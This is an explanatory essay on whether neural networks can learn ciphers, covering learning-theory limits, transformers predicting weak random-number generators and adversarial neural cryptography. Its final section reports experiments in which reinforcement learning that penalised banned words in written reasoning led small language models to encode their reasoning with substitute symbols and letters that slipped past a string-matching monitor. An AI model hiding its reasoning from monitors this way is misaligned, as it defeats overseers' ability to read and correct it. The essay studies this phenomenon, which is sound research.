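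This count assumes that one party already computes XOR. When both parties started from random weights, Ding, Engels and Yang's small networks failed even with a one-bit message and a one-bit key. That case has only one candidate pair, so the size of the search did not cause the failure.

A cipher that protects many messages with a short key gives Bob much less to work with. Any function of n bits that outputs +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, where each weight is the function's correlation with that parity. The squares of the weights add up to 1. In a pseudorandom function F(s, x), every one of these weights must be tiny, even though the key s counts as part of the input. To see this, suppose that F has correlation ρ with the parity of some key bits A and some input bits B:

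1. A tester without the key picks two random inputs x and x′ and obtains the function's two outputs.
2. She multiplies the outputs together, and multiplies the result by χ_B(x) χ_B(x′).
3. If the function is F_s, the product averages at least ρ² over the choice of key. The parity of the key bits is the same for both outputs, so it cancels and she does not need to know it.
4. If the function is truly random, the product averages almost exactly zero.

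The tester's advantage is about ρ²/2, which must be negligible. If no efficient tester can have an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰, for example, no correlation ρ with a parity exceeds about one part in 780 billion. With 256 bits of key and input, there are about 178 million parities of at most four bits, and the function's total weight on them, the sum of the squared correlations, is less than 10⁻¹⁵. Practically all of the function's weight is on parities of many bits, which means the function has high degree.

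Bob can learn the pad because it has a correlation of 1 with a two-bit parity. For the same reason, Alice cannot reuse the key, since a test for correlation with small parities would expose a reused pad almost at once. Barak and colleagues cite several studies that found that networks fit the low-degree part of a target first. A secure cipher with a short key has almost no low-degree part, so ordinary training has nothing to learn first. Some high-degree targets are still learnable because they contain a staircase of lower-degree terms, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning each term makes the next one easier to find. A pseudorandom function cannot contain the lower steps of such a staircase, because the test would detect them.

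High degree does not by itself make a cipher secure. Suppose the pad bit for a random string r is the parity of the bits of r that a 256-bit key s selects. An Eve who trains a network on known messages has to learn a random parity on 256 bits. By the variance bound her gradient is nearly useless, so the cipher would look completely secure against her in training. But each known message bit also gives her a linear equation in the bits of s, and a little over 256 equations normally determine the key. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds it in about 256³ operations, or 17 million, which take a computer less than a second.

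Alice and Bob would probably not reach that cipher by ordinary training either. As a function of r and s together, it has a correlation of only 2⁻²⁵⁶ with every parity. The usual defense against the elimination method is to flip some of the output bits at random. Barak and colleagues report that any algorithm is believed to need about nᵏ steps to learn even sparse parities with a little noise, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief.

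### Starting weights that contain an algorithm

Everything so far concerns gradients averaged over many inputs. Stochastic gradient descent can also use a single example x with label y, and the gradient is then (p_w(x) − y) times the derivative of the output. Anyone who knows w and x can usually work out y from this gradient. Individual gradients therefore carry all the information in the data, and averaging them removes almost all of it. Song and colleagues point out that this is why statistical-query bounds cannot rule out stochastic gradient descent.

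Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon noted in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from its gradients on a list of random inputs. Their later paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time, given small enough batches and carefully constructed starting weights. The construction does not depend on the target parity. More generally, Song and colleagues describe the result as showing that stochastic gradient descent is universal for polynomial-time learning, meaning that with a suitable network it can learn whatever some efficient algorithm can learn.

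This works because a network can act as a computer. The starting weights can hold a program such as Gaussian elimination, and the updates feed it examples and store its results. The theorem therefore refutes any claim that gradient training cannot in principle learn high-degree functions. It is much weaker evidence that Alice and Bob would discover a cipher, because a designer who can write Gaussian elimination into the starting weights could also write AES into them. Universality also doesn't help Eve against a pseudorandom function, since no efficient algorithm can learn one from examples.

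Training usually starts from random weights, drawn in the same way for every input. Abbe and Enric Boix-Adserà, in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), study the limits that come from this kind of symmetry. If the initial weights of a fully connected network are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling the order of its inputs doesn't change the distribution of starting networks, so training succeeds equally often on the shuffled task. A network that learns the parity of the first 20 bits out of 256 must therefore do as well, on average, on the parity of any other 20. So if a randomly chosen parity of 20 bits is hard to learn, any fixed one is just as hard, even if the trainer knows exactly which function she wants.

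The same argument applies to AES, which the learning theorem leaves open. A symmetric network that could learn AES from keys, inputs and outputs could also learn every version of AES with its 256 key and input bits reordered. There are up to 256! such versions, a number with 507 digits. If nearly all of them are uncorrelated with each other, which is a plausible assumption, the variance bound implies that the averaged gradient contains practically no signal. The argument does not apply to the parity of all the bits, because reordering the bits does not change that function.

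Designers can remove the symmetry by applying one small network to each message bit together with the key bit in the same position, which reduces the 496 candidate pairs to one. This makes the pad much easier to find, but the designers then deserve part of the credit for lining up the inputs.

### Feedback on the intermediate steps

A parity of many bits also becomes learnable if training provides the intermediate results. The XOR of 20 bits takes 19 steps: the first combines two of the bits, and each later step combines the running result with one more. If training supplies the correct value after each step, the learner only has to find one pair of values at a time, instead of searching 2.8 × 10²⁹ possible sets of 20 inputs. The last step has the most candidates, with 37,401 possible pairs among the 256 inputs and 18 earlier results.

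Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the effect using tuples of k small images. Each image showed a line sloping up or down, and the target was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. When the only feedback was the parity, training worked for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also provided the slope in each image, 2,500 steps were enough for every k they tried. They proved that, for an idealised version of the task, the signal from the parity shrinks exponentially with k.

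Current language models, which are built on a type of network called a transformer, can write down intermediate results as text, a practice known as chain of thought. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki prove that without intermediate supervision, exponentially small errors in the gradient can defeat any method that makes only polynomially many gradient queries. But a transformer can learn sparse parities efficiently when the steps are written out. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits with chain of thought, and a much less favourable one without it. It also cites Hahn and Rofin, who showed that transformers face a very steep loss landscape on this full parity. So even a single fixed target, with no set of bits to search for,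 can be hard for a particular architecture.

To train a network on a cipher's intermediate values, someone has to supply them. That person already knows the cipher, so the network is fitting a scheme rather than finding one. In the joint training of Alice and Bob, the feedback is whether the message arrived and whether Eve read it, which corresponds to the final parity in the picture experiment. If Eve can read a written chain of steps, the intermediate values in it can also reveal the key.

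Training by reward can be harder still. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that exploring some environments takes more computation than the matching prediction task, assuming a version of the noisy parity problem is hard.

### Transformers that predict weak generators

Researchers have recently tested gradient training on pseudorandom number generators, which produce long random-looking sequences from a short starting value. The transformers in these experiments have Eve's task, since they must predict the next output of a new sequence from its first outputs.

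Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the last by the rule

x_{t+1} = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

The test sequences used values of a and c that were not in the training data, so the model had to infer them from the outputs. These generators leak a lot of information when m is a power of two. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 0, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, and then it repeats. The numbers alternate between even and odd. Their remainders modulo 4 repeat the cycle 0, 3, 2, 1, and their remainders modulo 8 repeat every eight steps. In general, the k-th lowest bit has a period of 2ᵏ.

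The transformers learned to exploit this. Tao and colleagues examined a model with one layer and one attention head, the component that looks back at earlier numbers. The model copied the low bits from a number a power of two positions back, using the largest power that the sequence so far allowed, and used other positions to work out the high bits. Accuracy rose in steps at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and later power-of-two positions as more bits became predictable. Predicting each extra bit reduces the loss, so training rewards partial progress, which a secure generator would prevent.

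Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators. These update a hidden state by the same rule but scramble it before output. They XOR the state with a shifted copy of itself, discard about half the bits, and rotate or shift the rest by an amount that depends on the top bits. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, tried the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator with a state of 19,937 bits.

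| Experiment | Generator | Size | Accuracy on the next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Linear congruential, same modulus in training and test | m = 2³² | 100% |
| Tao and colleagues | Linear congruential, unseen modulus | m up to about 2¹⁶ | 60%, with enough outputs |
| Tao and Barkeshli | Linear congruential, only the top bit visible | m = 2¹⁶ | 95% at the 256th output |
| Tao and Barkeshli | Several permuted and truncated types, one model for all | 16-bit state, 8-bit output | Over 90% at the 512th output |
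| Tao and Barkeshli | The same types, one model each | 16-bit state, 8-bit output | Near 100% after 128 outputs |
| Tao and Barkeshli | One permuted type | m up to 2²² | Over 90% after about ½√m outputs |
| Li and Zeng | Mersenne Twister, cut to 8 or 12 bits | 19,937-bit state | 70–80% |

The Mersenne Twister result deserves little weight. Li and Zeng used small data sets, report the prediction test only briefly, and measured accuracy on the training data in their main simulation experiments. They also prove that a transformer with 17 layers and chain of thought can compute the generator, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. In any case, the generator uses only shifts, XORs and masks with fixed constants, so every output bit is a parity of state bits, and Gaussian elimination can recover the state from enough outputs.

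The results for congruential generators are much stronger, and they show that a trained Eve can analyze weak codes well. A model that recovers the pattern from one visible bit per number would also threaten a code that took its pads from such a generator. But training became harder as the generators grew. At m = 2²⁰, Tao and Barkeshli found that a model trained from random weights was stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when they started from a model that had already learned m = 2¹⁸, and mixing in sequences from a smaller generator also helped. In both cases, the researchers supplied an easier problem with the same structure, as with the intermediate steps of a parity.

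None of the generators in these experiments is meant to be secure, and Tao and Barkeshli leave secure ones to future work. The generators are also tiny by cryptographic standards. One with m = 2²² has about four million possible states, whereas AES has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

NumPy, a numerical library, uses a permuted congruential generator with a 128-bit state by default. If the ½√m rule held at that size, a transformer would need about 2⁶³ outputs before it could predict the next one, and reading them at a billion per second would take almost 300 years. That would not make the generator secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage that, given the generator's multiplier, recovers its internal state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

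## Networks trained to encrypt against an eavesdropping network

An early attempt to get secrecy from neural networks, described by Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001) in *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, did not include an eavesdropper in training. It let two networks agree on a secret key in public. In every round, both networks receive the same random input and announce one output bit, and a fixed rule determines how each adjusts its weights. After about 400 rounds, their weights are exact opposites, and the parties can use them as a key. Kanter and colleagues had no proof of security, but they simulated an eavesdropper with an identical network, and she took about 125 times as long as the parties. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir then broke the scheme in three ways in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*. In one attack, they ran 100 simulated networks and corrected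 the most likely mistake in any network whose output differed from the announced one. More than 90% of the time, at least one of the 100 matched one party before the other party did.

### Putting Eve into the training

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained two neural networks, Alice and Bob, against a third, Eve, which was trained at the same time. All three start from random weights. Alice receives a random message and a random key, each N bits long (N = 16 in most of the experiments), and outputs N real numbers between −1 and 1. Bob receives these numbers and the key, and Eve receives only the numbers. Every message comes with a fresh key, so Alice and Bob could use a one-time pad, but the design doesn't require one.

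Each network begins with a layer that connects every input to every output, so it can combine any message bit with any key bit. Four convolutional layers then apply small learned functions to groups of neighbouring values. Abadi and Andersen wanted the networks to learn how to pair message bits with key bits, so they did not specify the pairing by hand.

Eve's loss is E, the number of message bits she gets wrong. If Bob gets B bits wrong, the loss for Alice and Bob is

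B + (N/2 − E)² / (N/2)².

The second term is smallest when Eve gets half the bits wrong. If she got every bit wrong, she could flip all her answers and read the whole message. Training alternates between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two batches for Eve, which gives Eve a slight edge.

In one successful run, Bob learned to read a code that Eve was also gradually learning to read. Around step 10,000 Alice and Bob changed the code, and by step 15,000 Bob made almost no errors while Eve's accuracy was close to chance. So two networks can jointly switch from a code an eavesdropper can learn to read to one that depends on the key, at least when the key is as long as the message.

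An Eve trained alongside Alice may simply have fallen behind, so Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob, then reset Eve to random weights and retrained it five times, for up to 250,000 steps each. Six of 20 runs had already failed before this test, because Bob's error never fell below 0.05 bits or Eve's never rose above 7.3. In the other 14 runs, the best retrained Eve got between 4.67 and 6.97 of the 16 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1, compared with 8 for guessing. Each did better than the Eve that Alice and Bob had trained against.

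Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if the retrained Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. By that count, 10 of the 20 runs succeeded. With batches of 512 examples instead of 4,096, a third succeeded. Results for 32 and 64 bits were similar.

None of the 14 codes was cryptographically secure. Suppose Eve chooses a random message and a second message with every bit flipped, then receives an encryption of one of the two. She runs the retrained network, takes its guess for one randomly chosen bit, and picks the message that matches. A network that gets 6.1 of 16 bits wrong is right about a random bit 62% of the time, so she picks the correct message 62% of the time. Against the most resistant of the 14 codes, she is still correct about 56% of the time, while a secure cipher would limit her to negligibly more than 50%.

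Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that part of this leak comes from the squared term in the loss. Raising Eve's error from 7.3 bits to 8 reduces the loss by only 0.008, so the gradient toward a higher error is weak. They also tried losses that depend linearly on Eve's error, but did not get satisfactory results.

The real-valued ciphertext may leak far more than the retrained Eves recovered. By Kerckhoffs's rule, Eve may have a copy of Alice's network. With 16-bit messages and keys, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of message and key, and one computer could run Alice's network on all of them. If no two combinations produce exactly the same 16 numbers, the ciphertext identifies the message with certainty. The same search would fail against a one-time pad, because every possible message has a key that produces the observed ciphertext.

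Abadi and Andersen did not run such a search, but their report on one trained code suggests that it might work. The ciphertext often contained intermediate values instead of clear 0s and 1s, and flipping one key bit changed three to six of the 16 numbers significantly and others slightly. With that much variation, exact matches between ciphertexts are probably uncommon. A network trained by gradient descent would probably miss differences in the sixth decimal place, so retraining Eve is a poor test for this kind of leak.

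Abadi and Andersen also tested whether networks could learn what to encrypt. They generated four correlated numbers A, B, C and D. Alice received A, B and C, and had to publish an estimate of D that revealed nothing about C, along with a ciphertext that Bob could use to improve the estimate. At first, Eve's estimate of C was noticeably better than that of a "Blind Eve" who knew only how C was distributed. This advantage then fell to zero, while Bob's estimate of D became about as good as possible. However, this comparison used the Eve from training, and the retraining test had shown that such an Eve can understate a leak.

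Training worked less well for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret can decrypt. A fourth network turned Bob's secret into a public key that Alice and Eve both received. In most runs, a retrained Eve could decrypt nearly as well as Bob. One run withstood five retrained Eves, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read their messages. Abadi and Andersen suspect that this pair had relied on security by obscurity, since the networks were too simple to learn operations such as modular arithmetic.

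### A network that can only XOR

Abadi and Andersen showed that their code was not simply XOR, but they did not work out what it was. In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) objected that security against another neural network is no evidence of real security. They built a network simple enough that they could read the cipher from its weights.

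The network uses a smooth version of XOR. It represents a bit b as the angle arccos(1 − 2b), which is 0 for a 0 and π for a 1. Adding two angles is then equivalent to XORing their bits, because two 1s add up to 2π, a full turn, which is the same direction as 0. The network converts an angle a back into a bit by computing (1 − cos a)/2, which gives values between 0 and 1 for angles between 0 and π.

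The network, called CryptoNet, converts all message and key bits to angles, takes weighted sums, and converts the sums back. If every weight is an integer, a bit with an even weight contributes only full turns and drops out, so each output is the XOR of the bits with odd weights. The weights can take any real value during training, and Coutinho and colleagues rounded them to integers afterwards to see which cipher had emerged. The design narrows the search a great deal, because after rounding the network can express only codes made of XORs, but it does not force the network to use the key.

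In Coutinho and colleagues' experiments, Alice and Bob share one network, CryptoNet, so applying it twice with the same key must return the original message. They trained it with no Eve, with an Eve that sees only the ciphertext, and with an Eve that must tell which of two messages was encrypted, as in the chosen-plaintext game.

| Eve in training | Trials | Bob can read the messages | One-time pads with 4, 8 and 16 bits | One-time pads in total |
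|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Ciphertext only | 60 | 49 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Chosen plaintext | 60 | 59 | 19, 20, 19 | 58 |

Without an eavesdropping network (Eve), training did not reward the other networks for using the key. One pair's cipher only swapped message bit 0 with bit 1 and bit 2 with bit 6.

### How a shared key bit escapes the loss

Most codes trained against the ciphertext-only Eve did use the key, but they used some key bits more than once. Coutinho and colleagues compare such codes to the Vigenère cipher. They print one with eight message bits p₀ to p₇ and eight key bits k₀ to k₇, and two of its ciphertext bits are

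c₁ = p₃ ⊕ k₀ and c₃ = p₁ ⊕ k₀.

Eve can XOR the two, and the key bit cancels:

c₁ ⊕ c₃ = p₁ ⊕ p₃.

Eve now knows whether p₁ and p₃ are equal. In the same code, k₁ masks both p₄ and p₇, and k₂ masks both p₅ and p₆, so for every message she also learns whether p₄ equals p₇ and whether p₅ equals p₆. These three facts reduce the 256 possible messages to 32.

None of this lowers the eavesdropper's average error. If she finds that p₁ and p₃ are equal, she still has to guess whether both are 0 or both are 1, so she gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time.

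| Eve's guesses for two message bits | Separate key bits | Shared key bit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 25% | 50% |
| One right | 50% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 25% | 50% |
| Average number wrong | 1 | 1 |

In an extreme case, Alice could mask all 16 bits of a message with one key bit. Eve would then know that the message is either the ciphertext or the ciphertext with every bit flipped, but she would still get half the bits wrong on average. Alice and Bob's loss uses only the average of Eve's errors, so it would be as low as for a one-time pad, and training would not favor the pad over this code.

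The squared loss of Abadi and Andersen is somewhat better in this respect because they apply it to each example separately. If Eve gets either 0 or 16 bits wrong, Alice and Bob incur a large penalty even though her average is 8. But coordinating her guesses in this way doesn't lower Eve's own loss. With a single key bit, she could just as well guess half the positions as if the bit were 0 and the other half as if it were 1. She would then get exactly 8 bits wrong every time, and the penalty would disappear.

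The ciphertext-only loss does not favour distinct key bits, so pads should become rarer as messages get longer. If each of n message bits took one of n key bits at random, they would all get different key bits about 9% of the time for n = 4, 0.24% for n = 8, and once in roughly 880,000 attempts for n = 16. Coutinho and colleagues found pads in 10%, 10% and 0% of their trials at these three lengths. The comparison is rough because they ran only 20 trials at each length and because a CryptoNet can combine several key bits into one mask, which makes clashes less likely.

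The shared network also causes some of the leaks. In the printed code, p₁ and p₃ swap places. If Alice masked them with different bits, Bob would get each one XORed with both masks when he applied the same network, and he could not read the message. A shared CryptoNet can therefore swap two message bits only if it gives them the same mask, so every swap leaks. The design did not require the other two leaks in that code, which involve no swap.

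*Learning Secured Modulation With Deep Adversarial Neural Networks* (2020) applied adversarial training to radio signals. Its loss again pushes Eve's average error to 0.5, and a code with shared key bits would satisfy that loss too.

### What the stronger Eve changed

Eve can exploit the leak if she is told the two candidate messages. Suppose she receives two random messages and the eight-bit code's encryption of one of them. If the messages differ in any of the three XORs that the code reveals, she can identify the right one with certainty. Seven pairs in eight differ this way, and she guesses on the rest, so she is right 94% of the time. Even a code that reveals a single XOR lets her be right 75% of the time. Her success rate is limited to 50% only if no combination of ciphertext bits reveals anything about the message, and among the codes that CryptoNet can express, only one-time pads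 achieve this.

Training against the stronger Eve produced one-time pads in 58 of 60 trials, up from 4 of 60. In one of the remaining two trials, Bob could not read the messages. In the other he could, but the code was not a one-time pad. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that training also became more reliable because the stronger Eve ruled out the many insecure solutions that had previously been acceptable.

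The researchers changed Eve's training and network as well as the type of attack. The ciphertext-only Eve trained on 10 batches for every 5 that Alice and Bob received, and the chosen-plaintext Eve on 60 for every 3, which is ten times as much relative to Alice and Bob. The chosen-plaintext Eve's network also began with the same angle conversion as CryptoNet, which suits it to finding XORs. The researchers increased the number of XOR-like combinations it could examine until it had, in their words, "great power to break the kind of cryptograms learned by Alice and Bob". The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes. However, the ciphertext-only Eve could not have closed the gap with more training alone, because even if she makes the best possible use of a shared key bit, her average error remains one half.

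Their chosen-plaintext game is also easier on Alice and Bob than the standard one. Alice draws a new key every time, so Eve cannot ask for encryptions of other messages under the same key. If she could, she would break the pads immediately by asking for an encryption of all zeros, which is the key with its bits in a different order, and using it to decrypt the challenge.

Despite their success, Coutinho and colleagues write that the game alone does not guarantee security, and that designing an adversary capable of breaking real ciphers is in general "a hard open problem". Their Eve was strong enough because they knew in advance that Alice and Bob could only produce XORs. Of the three senses of "discover", CryptoNet is closest to the one in which the designers build in the scheme, although training from random weights did find which bits to combine.

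### Why a one-bit pad can be harder than a 16-bit one

In a 2025 course project at MIT, Ding and colleagues found that their small networks failed to learn even a one-bit pad unless one side was fixed to compute XOR. Alice, the encrypting network, usually got stuck sending 0 whatever the message and key were, and a transformer had similar results.

Ding and colleagues rounded Alice's output to 0 or 1 before sending it. This leaves only 2⁴ = 16 possible codes, because each code assigns one output bit to each of the four combinations of message bit and key bit. The loss for each code is Bob's error rate minus Eve's, which is easy to calculate if both decode as well as possible.

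| Alice's output | Number of codes | Bob's error | Eve's error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The key bit or its opposite | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The message bit or its opposite | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| One of the four combinations differs from the rest, as in AND | 8 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| XOR or its opposite | 2 | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |

Fourteen of the 16 codes score the same. Sending a constant scores no worse than sending the message in the clear, and a code such as AND scores no better, even though it partly mixes the key with the message. Alice therefore has to reach XOR in a single step. Ding and colleagues trained Alice with an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding, but that gradient belongs to a smoother problem than the one that determines Alice's loss. They attribute the failure to the uneven loss surface that rounding creates and to the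 difficulty of training against an opponent, and say that better optimizers might succeed.

CryptoNet lets Alice move to XOR gradually. In a one-bit CryptoNet where the message bit has weight 1 and the key bit has weight w, the ciphertext is the message itself at w = 0 and the one-time pad at w = 1. If Eve uses the ciphertext unchanged as her guess, the formulas of Coutinho and colleagues give an average error of sin²(πw)/4 for Bob and sin²(πw/2)/2 for Eve. Coutinho and colleagues multiplied Eve's error by 5 in the ciphertext-only trials, whereas Ding and colleagues gave both errors equal weight. The table applies both losses to the one-bit CryptoNet.

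| Key weight w | Bob's error | Eve's error | Loss with Eve's error counted once | Loss with Eve's error counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.241 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | −1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.427 | −0.302 | −2.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −2.500 |

When Eve's error is multiplied by 5 in the loss, the loss falls steadily from w = 0 to w = 1, so gradient descent can follow it from plain text to the pad. With a multiplier of 1, the loss rises until w = 1/3 before it falls, because Bob's error grows sooner than Eve's. A pair that started near plain text would therefore return to it. Any multiplier of at least 2 removes this initial rise. The calculation is idealized and assumes a naive Eve, but it suggests that the weighting of the loss matters as well as the rounding.

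Ding and colleagues' loss also subtracts Eve's error without a limit, which may have contributed. Alice and Bob therefore score best at a moment when Eve is wrong about everything, and she can then recover by flipping her answers. Coutinho and colleagues capped Eve's contribution at one half, and Abadi and Andersen, who had no satisfactory results with linear losses, used a squared term.

Real-valued signals make training easier, but they leave traces of the message in the decimal places. At w = 0.9, a naive Eve in the one-bit example has an average error of 49%. But the ciphertext is either 0 or 0.976 for a message of 0, and either 1 or 0.024 for a message of 1, so an Eve who can tell 0.976 from 1 can read every message. Coutinho and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding the weights after training, which works in CryptoNet because integer weights compute exact XORs. Nobody knows how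 to round the weights of a general network, such as the one Abadi and Andersen used, so that a good approximate cipher becomes an exact one. Abadi and Andersen tried methods for sending discrete signals but give no results for them.

### How much a failed Eve proves

The history of neural key exchange shows how a convincing test can rely on the wrong attacker. Kanter and colleagues assumed that the best attack was to train a copy of one party's network. Klimov and colleagues explain why that attack fails with a simplified version in which each network has two hidden units and the parties update their weights only when their announced bits agree. Suppose that each hidden unit matches its counterpart in the other party's network with probability p. If the announced bits agree, then either both units match or neither does, so both match with probability

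p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.8, the two parties' corresponding units match 94% of the time in the rounds when they update. The eavesdropper cannot control when those updates happen, so each of its units matches only 80% of the time in the same rounds, and the parties converge faster than it can follow.

A copy of Bob is therefore a particularly weak attacker against this scheme. The genetic attack of Klimov and colleagues avoids the problem by simulating many networks at once. Whenever the parties update, each network branches into four variants, one for every combination of hidden outputs that fits the announced bit. Once there are 2,500 networks, the attacker deletes those that predict the wrong bit. In more than half of the tests, one of the networks reached the key before the parties had fully synchronized.

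Supporters of the scheme responded by making it harder to attack. Ruttor, Kinzel and colleagues (2005) report in *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* that a larger range of possible weights makes the attack that corrects likely mistakes exponentially less successful, while the parties need only polynomially more time. But *Security of neural cryptography* (Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues, 2004) had already described an attack in which many cooperating attackers recovered the key, after the protocol had seemed secure against the earlier attacks.

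Neural attackers also do poorly against ordinary ciphers that cryptanalysts can break. In *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019), Xiao, Hao and Yao trained networks to predict ciphertexts from messages under a fixed key. They tested versions of DES, an old standard cipher that repeats the same scrambling step for 16 rounds, shortened to one, two or three rounds. They also tested Hitag2, a car-key cipher that researchers had already cracked.

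| Cipher | Best accuracy per bit | Accuracy without learning anything useful |
|---|---|---|
| DES, 1 round | 99.7% | 75% |
| DES, 2 rounds | Above chance | 50% |
| DES, 3 rounds | 50% | 50% |
| Hitag2 | 98% | 50% |

One round of DES leaves half the bits unscrambled, so even a poor attacker gets 75% of them right. On three rounds, the networks still did no better than chance after about a million examples, although cryptanalysts have published attacks on all 16 rounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the simplicity of their networks, which had at most a few hidden layers and ran on a laptop. Larger networks might do better.

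How secure a cipher appeared also depended on the network used to attack it. A network with one wide hidden layer predicted one-round DES almost perfectly, while two deeper, narrower ones did no better than the 75% baseline. On Hitag2, the deep, narrow network did better than the wide one. Accuracy on Hitag2 also rose from about 66% with 65,536 examples to 98% with a million. An experimenter who had tried only one network, or stopped at 65,536 examples, could have judged these ciphers much stronger than they are. Abadi and Andersen reset and retrained Eve five times, which guards against unlucky starting weights but doesn't test other architectures.

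*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) gives a more general reason to expect learned ciphers to be weak. It treats a network's weights as a secret key, its inputs as messages and its outputs as ciphertexts. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist chosen-plaintext attacks, even though this was their main goal, so the paper argues that networks built for other purposes will almost certainly be vulnerable. One example is *NeuraCrypt* (2021), which encodes medical images with a random, untrained network. Its own designers could attack it successfully once they had pairs of images and encodings. The argument applies less directly to Alice and Bob, because they are trained for secrecy, though only against the Eve used in training.

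### The missing short key

In their main experiments, Abadi and Andersen, Coutinho and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all supply a fresh key as long as the message, so none of the experiments requires anything like a pseudorandom function. Abadi and Andersen deliberately left out the step of generating a key from a shorter seed, and also gave Alice no random input. Coutinho and colleagues call it an open problem whether a network can learn to encrypt a very long message with a small key, as practical ciphers do.

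Shortening the key in these experiments would not test this. With a ciphertext-only Eve, Alice and Bob can reach the best possible loss using a single key bit, so training would reward a code that reveals almost the whole message. A chosen-plaintext Eve would penalise that code, but Alice and Bob would then only need to stretch the key into a longer pad that is good enough to fool her. If she were no stronger than the networks of Xiao and colleagues, a pad as weak as three rounds of DES would be enough.

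Strengthening Eve makes training difficult for Bob again, because his gradient contains less information about how to use the key as Alice's pad gets closer to the output of a pseudorandom function.

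## Codes that emerge when reinforcement learning penalises visible reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing is both sender and receiver, because the same weights write each line and later read it. The model therefore only has to read its own code, whereas two separate networks have to converge on a shared one. If training penalises certain words but the model still needs what they express to reach its answer, using a code earns more reward than reasoning plainly or not reasoning at all.

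Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested whether reinforcement learning finds such codes. They trained small language models with the reward

r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task rewards a correct final answer and p_CoT is a penalty that grows with the number of banned strings in the written reasoning. The monitor was a short program that searched the text for a list of strings. It could not interpret what it read and did not learn during training. In the main runs, the prompts did not ask the model to use a code.

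A model could avoid the penalty by writing no reasoning at all, so Skaf and colleagues chose tasks where written reasoning greatly improves the answers. In two of the three tasks, they also penalised very short responses. They call reasoning load-bearing if the model needs the particular tokens (words or pieces of words) that it writes.

### Synonyms, lookalikes and single letters

In the first task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, had to work out products such as 234 × 789 by breaking them into smaller ones. The researchers banned the asterisk, and the model switched to the word "times". They then banned seven symbols, words and fragments, including "times", and the model switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. Finally, they asked a language model for alternatives and banned about 70 of them, and Qwen found a different Unicode character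 that looks like an asterisk. A person could still follow the reasoning in all three cases.

In the second task, the model was told which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it had to name the final side. The researchers first penalised "Heads" and "Tails", and later the letters H and T as well. In the run they describe most fully, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. Other runs produced P and D, or S and D. Unlike the multiplication symbols, these letters have no apparent connection in meaning to the words they replaced, according to Skaf and colleagues.

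The letters may be less arbitrary than they look. The researchers had reported the same experiments earlier in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025), a post from the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers. In one solution quoted there, the model wrote the letters S, L, R, L, S, R, and the researchers think that S means "same side as before". A reader of the post suggested that in the runs with S and D, the letters might stand for "same" and "different", the relations given in the question. If so, the model was abbreviating its input rather than recording which side was up. In another run, the model only replaced H and T with lookalike characters.

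Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model relied on its letters by writing the start of its reasoning on 320 problems and letting it continue.

| Start of the reasoning supplied by the researchers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

An accuracy near 50% could result from guessing or from relying on the supplied letter. If the coin shows heads after the first flip in half the problems, R is correct in half of them and wrong in the rest. One wrong state reverses every state after it, so a model that always relied on the letter would score about 50%. On the same assumption, the measured figures imply that the model recovered from a wrong letter about one time in eight. Skaf and colleagues also read some of the outputs and found that the model continued as if the supplied letter were correct. This is good evidence that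 the model used the letters to work out its answers in the coin task. The researchers did not run the test on the multiplication task.

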